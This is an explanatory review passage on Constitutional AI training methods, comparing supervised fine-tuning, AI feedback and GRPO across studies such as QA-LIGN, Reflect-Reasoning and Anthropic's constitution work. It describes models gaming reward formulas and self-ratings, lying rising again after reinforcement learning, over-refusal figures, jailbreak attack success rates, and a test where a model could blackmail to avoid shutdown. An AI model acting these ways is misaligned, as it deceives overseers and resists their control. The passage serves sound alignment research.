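Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search for answers that satisfy that rule. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked the summariser's best summaries almost as well as a reward model of the summariser's size.

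Harmless answers may also be easier to judge than to write. Spotting theft tips in an answer, for example, is probably easier than writing a refusal that is calm, specific and useful. But a canned refusal is very easy to write, so if the judge accepts one, judging is no longer much easier than writing, and SFT could teach the behaviour as well as AI feedback.

### Using the same help for answers or judgments

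An expert's answer can be an example for a model to imitate or a guide for a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these uses on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 either with SFT or with GRPO on answers it generated during training.

| Training | HealthBench score |
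|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| GRPO, judge gives an overall rating | 23.9% |
| GRPO, judge compares each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| GRPO, judge uses criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Reference answers helped far more when they guided the judge than when the model was trained to imitate them. This is the opposite of the result with GPT-4's answers, and the use of fresh answers may partly explain the difference. The test favours the last method, because HealthBench also scores answers against written criteria, and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing. Training with a judge that had neither a reference nor criteria beat SFT by only 3.5 points.

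*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with DPO on fixed pairs. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model served as both teacher and critic for a 7-billion-parameter version already trained to follow instructions. The larger model rated answers overall in one condition and against a checklist written for each prompt in another, where small programs helped check requirements such as a word count.

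| Further training | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| SFT on the larger model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| DPO, overall ratings | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| DPO, checklist ratings | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

IFEval and InFoBench test whether answers meet specific requirements, while the other two tests compare them with another model's answers. SFT on a larger model's answers made the model worse on all four tests, while checklist feedback from the same larger model made it better. AI feedback can therefore outperform SFT even when the teacher and critic are the same model. The starting point probably matters, since this model had already been instruction-tuned and had less to gain from imitation than a pretrained one.

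The ordinary judge didn't help, so the gain depended on how the larger model was asked to judge. The checklists may be less useful for harmlessness, since on RewardBench's safety questions the checklist method picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a specialised reward model.

### Feedback from a judge no stronger than the student

All of these judges were larger or more specialised than the model they trained, or at least separate from it. Ye and Benton tested a case closer to Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from its own ratings. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. Each learned through GRPO, with rewards from either a stronger Claude model or a copy of itself. The stronger model also scored the results.

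| Model in training | Gain with the stronger judge | Share of that gain with itself as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39 points | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 points | 39% |

Training on their own judgments improved the models by about 3 and 7 points. Within a few hundred steps, the stronger judge's scores began to fall while the models' ratings of their own answers kept rising. These figures are also on the high side, because the researchers used the stronger judge to find the best point before the decline. A team without a stronger judge would need another way to decide when to stop training.

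When the stronger model wrote a scoring guide for Qwen3-8B, the weaker judge, and revised it during training, the share of the gain recovered rose from 8% to as much as 35%. For Haiku, a guide did no better than the original instructions. Fine-tuning the judge on the stronger model's written assessments worked much better, recovering at least about 80% of the gain for Qwen and all of it for Haiku, but it requires a stronger model, which Constitutional AI does not use.

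These results make it plausible that self-judgment gives a modest gain, and a larger one for more capable models, but two models on two different tasks can't establish a trend. Stories and research plans also have no obvious upper limit on quality. Training a model to avoid harmful answers may demand less of the judge, since many of the remaining failures should be easier to recognise than a mediocre story.

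## Training that rewards answers directly for following a constitution

Some recent versions of Constitutional AI drop the preference model. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scores each new answer against the constitution, and that score is the reward. Lee and colleagues' direct RLAIF was a forerunner of this approach. Later methods add a supervised stage that teaches the model to apply written principles to its own drafts.

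Under the 2022 method, a new constitution would have required new labels and a new preference model. A judge model that is given the principles each time it grades an answer requires neither, but it has to run on every answer the assistant writes in training.

### Comparing answers within a group

The methods below use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward the model should expect on a prompt. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the benchmark. If r_i is the reward for answer i, μ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is:

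A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the model writes five answers with an average reward of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.48.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Declines, explains why, suggests how to raise the worry | 0.8 | 1.26 |
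| Declines and explains why | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Declines with a lecture | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.0 | −0.42 |
| Gives instructions | −0.6 | −1.68 |

The canned refusal is harmless, but training makes it less likely because other answers in the group decline better. If the other four answers had all given instructions, the same refusal would have had the highest advantage.

An answer's advantage depends only on how its score compares with the others in its group. If four answers score −1 and the fifth scores −0.9, the fifth gets an advantage of 2, the highest possible in a group of five, although it is almost as bad as the others. Dividing by σ magnifies small differences. This helps when every answer is poor and one is slightly better, but it also magnifies the judge's errors when the answers are about equally good.

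### Rewarding a draft and its revision

Two studies moved critique and revision into the answer itself, so the reward has to cover both the draft and the revised version.

In *QA-LIGN*, the constitution has three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini expanded them into 167 questions on 40 topics, which the researchers lightly edited. Some questions are pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the answer encourages illegal activity. Others ask for a grade, which counts as 1 for an A, 0.5 for a B, 0.1 for a C, −0.5 for a D and −1 for an F. An answer that fails any check on a topic scores −1 for that topic. Otherwise, its score is the lowest grade it received there. Averaging the topics gives a score s for each principle, and the reward for one version of the answer is:

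R = min(s_harmless, (s_helpful + s_honest + s_harmless) / 3)

If an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.3 for harmlessness, the reward is −0.3 rather than the average of 0.5, so a harmful answer can't make up for the harm by being helpful.

The total reward combines the draft's reward, R₁, with the revision's, R₂. If the revision is better than the draft, the total is:

R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁)

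If it isn't, the total is:

R₁ + R₂ − (R₁ − R₂)

The researchers intended the first formula to encourage genuine self-correction, but it can reward a worse draft. It simplifies to 11R₂ − 9R₁, and the second formula simplifies to 2R₂. For a given revision, a better draft therefore never raises the total, and it lowers the total whenever the revision improves on the draft. If two attempts both end in a revision worth 0.6, but one draft was worth 0.6 and the other −0.8, the totals are 1.2 and 13.8 respectively, so GRPO favours the attempt with the harmful draft.

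The researchers found that harmful drafts persisted after their short training run. They expected longer training to improve the drafts, but the formula suggests it could make them worse.

Bell and colleagues guarded against this problem in their Reflect-Reasoning method. Their judge first compares the draft with the untrained model's answer to the same prompt, then compares the revision with the draft. A model that spoils its draft to make the revision look better will lose the first comparison. The total reward is a weighted sum of six parts:

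R = w₁·format + w₂·draft + w₃·revision + w₄·both + w₅·rank + w₆·length

- **Format** measures whether the response has the required structure.
- **Draft** is 1 if the draft beats the untrained model's answer, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.
- **Revision** scores the second comparison in a similar way, with a separate limit on the penalty for losing. It is 0 if the model keeps its draft.
- **Both** is 2 if the model wins both comparisons and 0 otherwise.
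- **Rank** runs from 1 for the best final answer in the group to −1 for the worst.
- **Length** is 0 for responses of up to 512 tokens and falls gradually to −1 for longer ones.

The two methods also teach different skills. The 167 questions never change, so a model can learn their requirements. Reflect-Reasoning draws a new constitution for each training prompt from a pool of 125 principles, and Bell and colleagues tested the models on 16 principles outside the pool. Their models therefore had to learn to apply whatever principles they were given.

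### Attack success before and after GRPO

*QA-LIGN* started from a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that another developer had trained to answer harmful requests. It fine-tuned this model on 500 examples of drafts, reflections and revisions, then ran 100 GRPO updates on 1,600 other harmful prompts, with five attempts at each. The table gives attack success rates on six sets of harmful prompts.

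| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 91.2% | 80.6% | 34.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 81.3% | 76.3% | 36.7% |
| ALERT | 40.9% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 85.0% | 67.3% | 13.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 78.3% | 75.3% | 26.9% |
| SORRY-Bench | 63.6% | 72.3% | 30.5% |
| Simple average | 73.4% | 72.2% | 26.1% |

The supervised stage hardly changed average attack success, while reinforcement learning cut it by almost two-thirds. The scoring may exaggerate this contrast, because the researchers scored only the revision and counted any response without one as harmful. On ALERT, attack success rose by 20 points after the model had trained on examples with safer revisions. Missing revisions could explain that rise. If so, some of the later improvement came from the model learning to include a revision. The scores also exclude harmful drafts, so they would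 understate the harm in any product that showed users the whole response.

The supervised stage was also tiny, because the researchers mainly wanted to teach the format. They did not fine-tune a model on good revisions for the 1,600 reinforcement-learning prompts, so their results show how much GRPO adds to a weak supervised stage, and it might add much less to a strong one.

They compared GRPO with DPO. For DPO, they paired a preferred answer to each of the 1,600 prompts from Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.1 with a rejected one from the starting model. The attack success rate, weighted by the number of prompts in each test, was 18.7% after 100 GRPO updates, 34.9% after 100 DPO updates and 18.4% after 800 DPO updates. On a separate set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 43.0% for the longer DPO run and 51.8% for GRPO.

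The researchers describe GRPO as more efficient than DPO because it needed fewer updates, but each update took far more computation. Their formula gives about 13,000 judge calls per update, based on 16 prompts, five attempts per prompt and 167 questions per attempt. DPO needs no judge during training.

GRPO had a clearer advantage in reducing over-refusal. The final model refused 0.67% of harmless test prompts, compared with 6.5% for the longer DPO run and about 5% for the starting model. The paper reports no over-refusal figure for the model after SFT alone.

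### Following new principles

For Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues reported results for each stage separately on Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers better followed the 16 new principles. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers to those from two versions of the untrained model. The first version had the principles in its prompt, and the second also had instructions to critique and revise.

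| Training | Win rate against principles in the prompt | Win rate against prompted critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the untrained model as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO with a GPT model as judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

Here the supervised stage helped considerably, and reinforcement learning added a further clear improvement, with margins of error of only two to four points. The fully trained model won 82.9% of comparisons with the prompted one even when Bell and colleagues counted only cases where both had revised their drafts, so the trained model's more frequent revision doesn't explain the result.

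The win rates may be a little high. In a check with 162 human annotators, the majority preferred the trained model in 85.3% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%. Tulu's final answers were also 63.5% longer than those from prompted critique and revision. However, win rates across the five models the team trained barely changed when the team counted only comparisons in which the trained model's answer was shorter.

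Following principles better did not make a model less likely to help with harmful requests. When the prompt contained no principles, the attack success rate on direct requests from the HarmBench safety test was 7.5% both before and after the full training. The models had less room to improve than the deliberately uncensored Llama.

Across all five models, the number of refusals stayed almost the same, but the share that gave neither an explanation nor an alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5%. The share that offered an alternative rose from 66.4% to 91.1%. These figures cover both stages together, so they don't show whether SFT or GRPO made refusals less evasive.

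### Self-judging with outside help

The middle row of the Reflect-Reasoning table is closest to the original idea of a model supervising itself. When an untrained copy of the model was the judge, the model made about two-thirds of the improvement it made with a GPT judge. Ye and Benton had found much smaller shares, 8% and 39%, when models learned from their own ratings of stories and research plans.

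The tasks and measures differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but explicit principles probably make judging easier. It is easier to decide which of two answers better follows a request for age-appropriate language than to decide how good a story is. *QA-LIGN* used its starting model as the judge, guided by 167 specific questions. It chose an uncensored judge partly because safety-trained models often refuse to assess harmful text.

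Both studies used stronger models at some stage. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques and revisions in Bell and colleagues' supervised examples, and the 167 questions came from Claude and GPT models. But Tulu's improvement after SFT came from training with a judge no stronger than the model being trained, so it can't be due only to imitation of a stronger judge.

### A gain in honesty that disappeared

Reinforcement learning can also undo what earlier training taught. For *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules. Three were about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The other two told the model to prefer six particular cheeses and to favour America. The original model had neither preference, so they showed clearly how much the trained model had learned.

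Training had three stages:

1. The model trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents that described the rules and a model that followed them.
2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,104 answers. Of these, 2,052 were to questions about situations covered by the constitution, and the rest were to mathematics and coding problems.
3. The model went through 60 GRPO steps, with 16 answers to each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether answers followed the constitution.

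The researchers repeated this with three constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules. By the end, all three models almost always chose a listed cheese over a disliked one and an American company over a foreign one.

Scores for scientific knowledge and instruction following dropped after the document stage, but by the end of reinforcement learning they were close to the original model's. The constitution judge may not have caused this recovery, because only about 28% of the prompts in the last stage were constitution questions. Most of the others were mathematics, coding and general chat.

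The result for honesty was worse. On factual questions from MASK, a test that separates lying from being wrong, the models lied less after the document and supervised stages. After reinforcement learning, the rate of lying returned close to its starting level, even though the constitution required honesty and the judge checked answers against it.

The researchers did not isolate the cause, but the training questions may be part of it. The instructions for writing them called for plain, ordinary requests and ruled out role-play and hypotheticals, so few of the questions may have covered situations where the model was likely to lie. If all 16 answers to a question are honest, honesty does not affect their advantages, and GRPO reinforces whatever other qualities the judge scored highly. The gain in honesty could then fade even if the judge never rewarded a lie.

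Other safety results were mixed. The trained models gave fewer harmful answers than the original model when requests were disguised as mathematics problems. But two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often in a test of agentic misalignment, which puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers ran the training only once for each constitution, so small differences could be due to chance.

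### The two stages in current Claude training

Anthropic still uses both supervised and reinforcement learning, but it now also trains Claude on documents about the constitution. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 announcement that Claude writes and ranks answers and also creates data to help it "learn and understand the constitution". In the constitution, Askell and colleagues describe "training on documents like this one" as a way to strengthen and stabilise Claude's character.

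Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, described the other two stages in a podcast interview, *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). For supervised learning, Claude can generate conversations where the constitution might be relevant, read the full document and think carefully about what it would recommend. For reinforcement learning, Claude can read the document and a couple of answers, then decide which answer fits the document better, and those decisions create the reward.

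In 2022, the feedback model applied one short principle at a time, but Askell thinks more capable models benefit from as much context as possible. It is unclear from her description whether Claude's judgments are used to reward answers directly or to train a preference model first, so current Claude training may differ from the methods above in that respect.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the supervised data in more detail in *Teaching Claude Why*. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude first answered under instructions to follow the constitution, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote its answer.

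This rewriting step resembles the revision step of 2022, and it produced most of the improvement. Before training, the average misalignment rate on three tests with fictional dilemmas was 22%. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers lowered it to about 1%, while fine-tuning on the first answers lowered it only to 19%.

The reasons given in an answer also mattered. In another experiment, the team trained the model on examples of it behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the tests, which cut misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team mostly used SFT because experiments were quicker to run, but reported, without giving figures, that reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards had similar effects.

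### Does earlier training survive reinforcement learning?

To find out, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and put each through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Supervised examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agentic tasks |
| 2 | Yes | Same as version 1 |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
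| 4 | Yes | Answers to questions about the model's values |

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the versions that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning, both in avoiding misaligned behaviour and in showing actively admirable behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues went further, writing that the effect of the earlier training "not only survives RL, but in fact interacts positively with RL".

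Version 1 never caught up, so the earlier training evidently contributed something that this amount of reinforcement learning could not replace. Comparing versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of training on the documents. It is less clear whether better supervised examples would have had a lasting effect on their own, because both versions that received them had also trained on the documents.

The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the loss of honesty in gpt-oss-20b. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which encouraged much the same behaviour as the earlier training. Most of the prompts in the gpt-oss-20b experiment were about other things. Earlier gains may last better when later rewards cover the same behaviour, though neither study tested this directly.

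Making the reinforcement-learning tasks more varied also helped slightly. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness tasks had been simple chats with a harmful request. When the team kept the users' requests the same but added varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, results on the fictional dilemmas improved slightly faster.

Kutasov and colleagues don't regard training on documents and supervised examples as a replacement for good reinforcement learning. They don't expect such training to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its training tasks encourage that.
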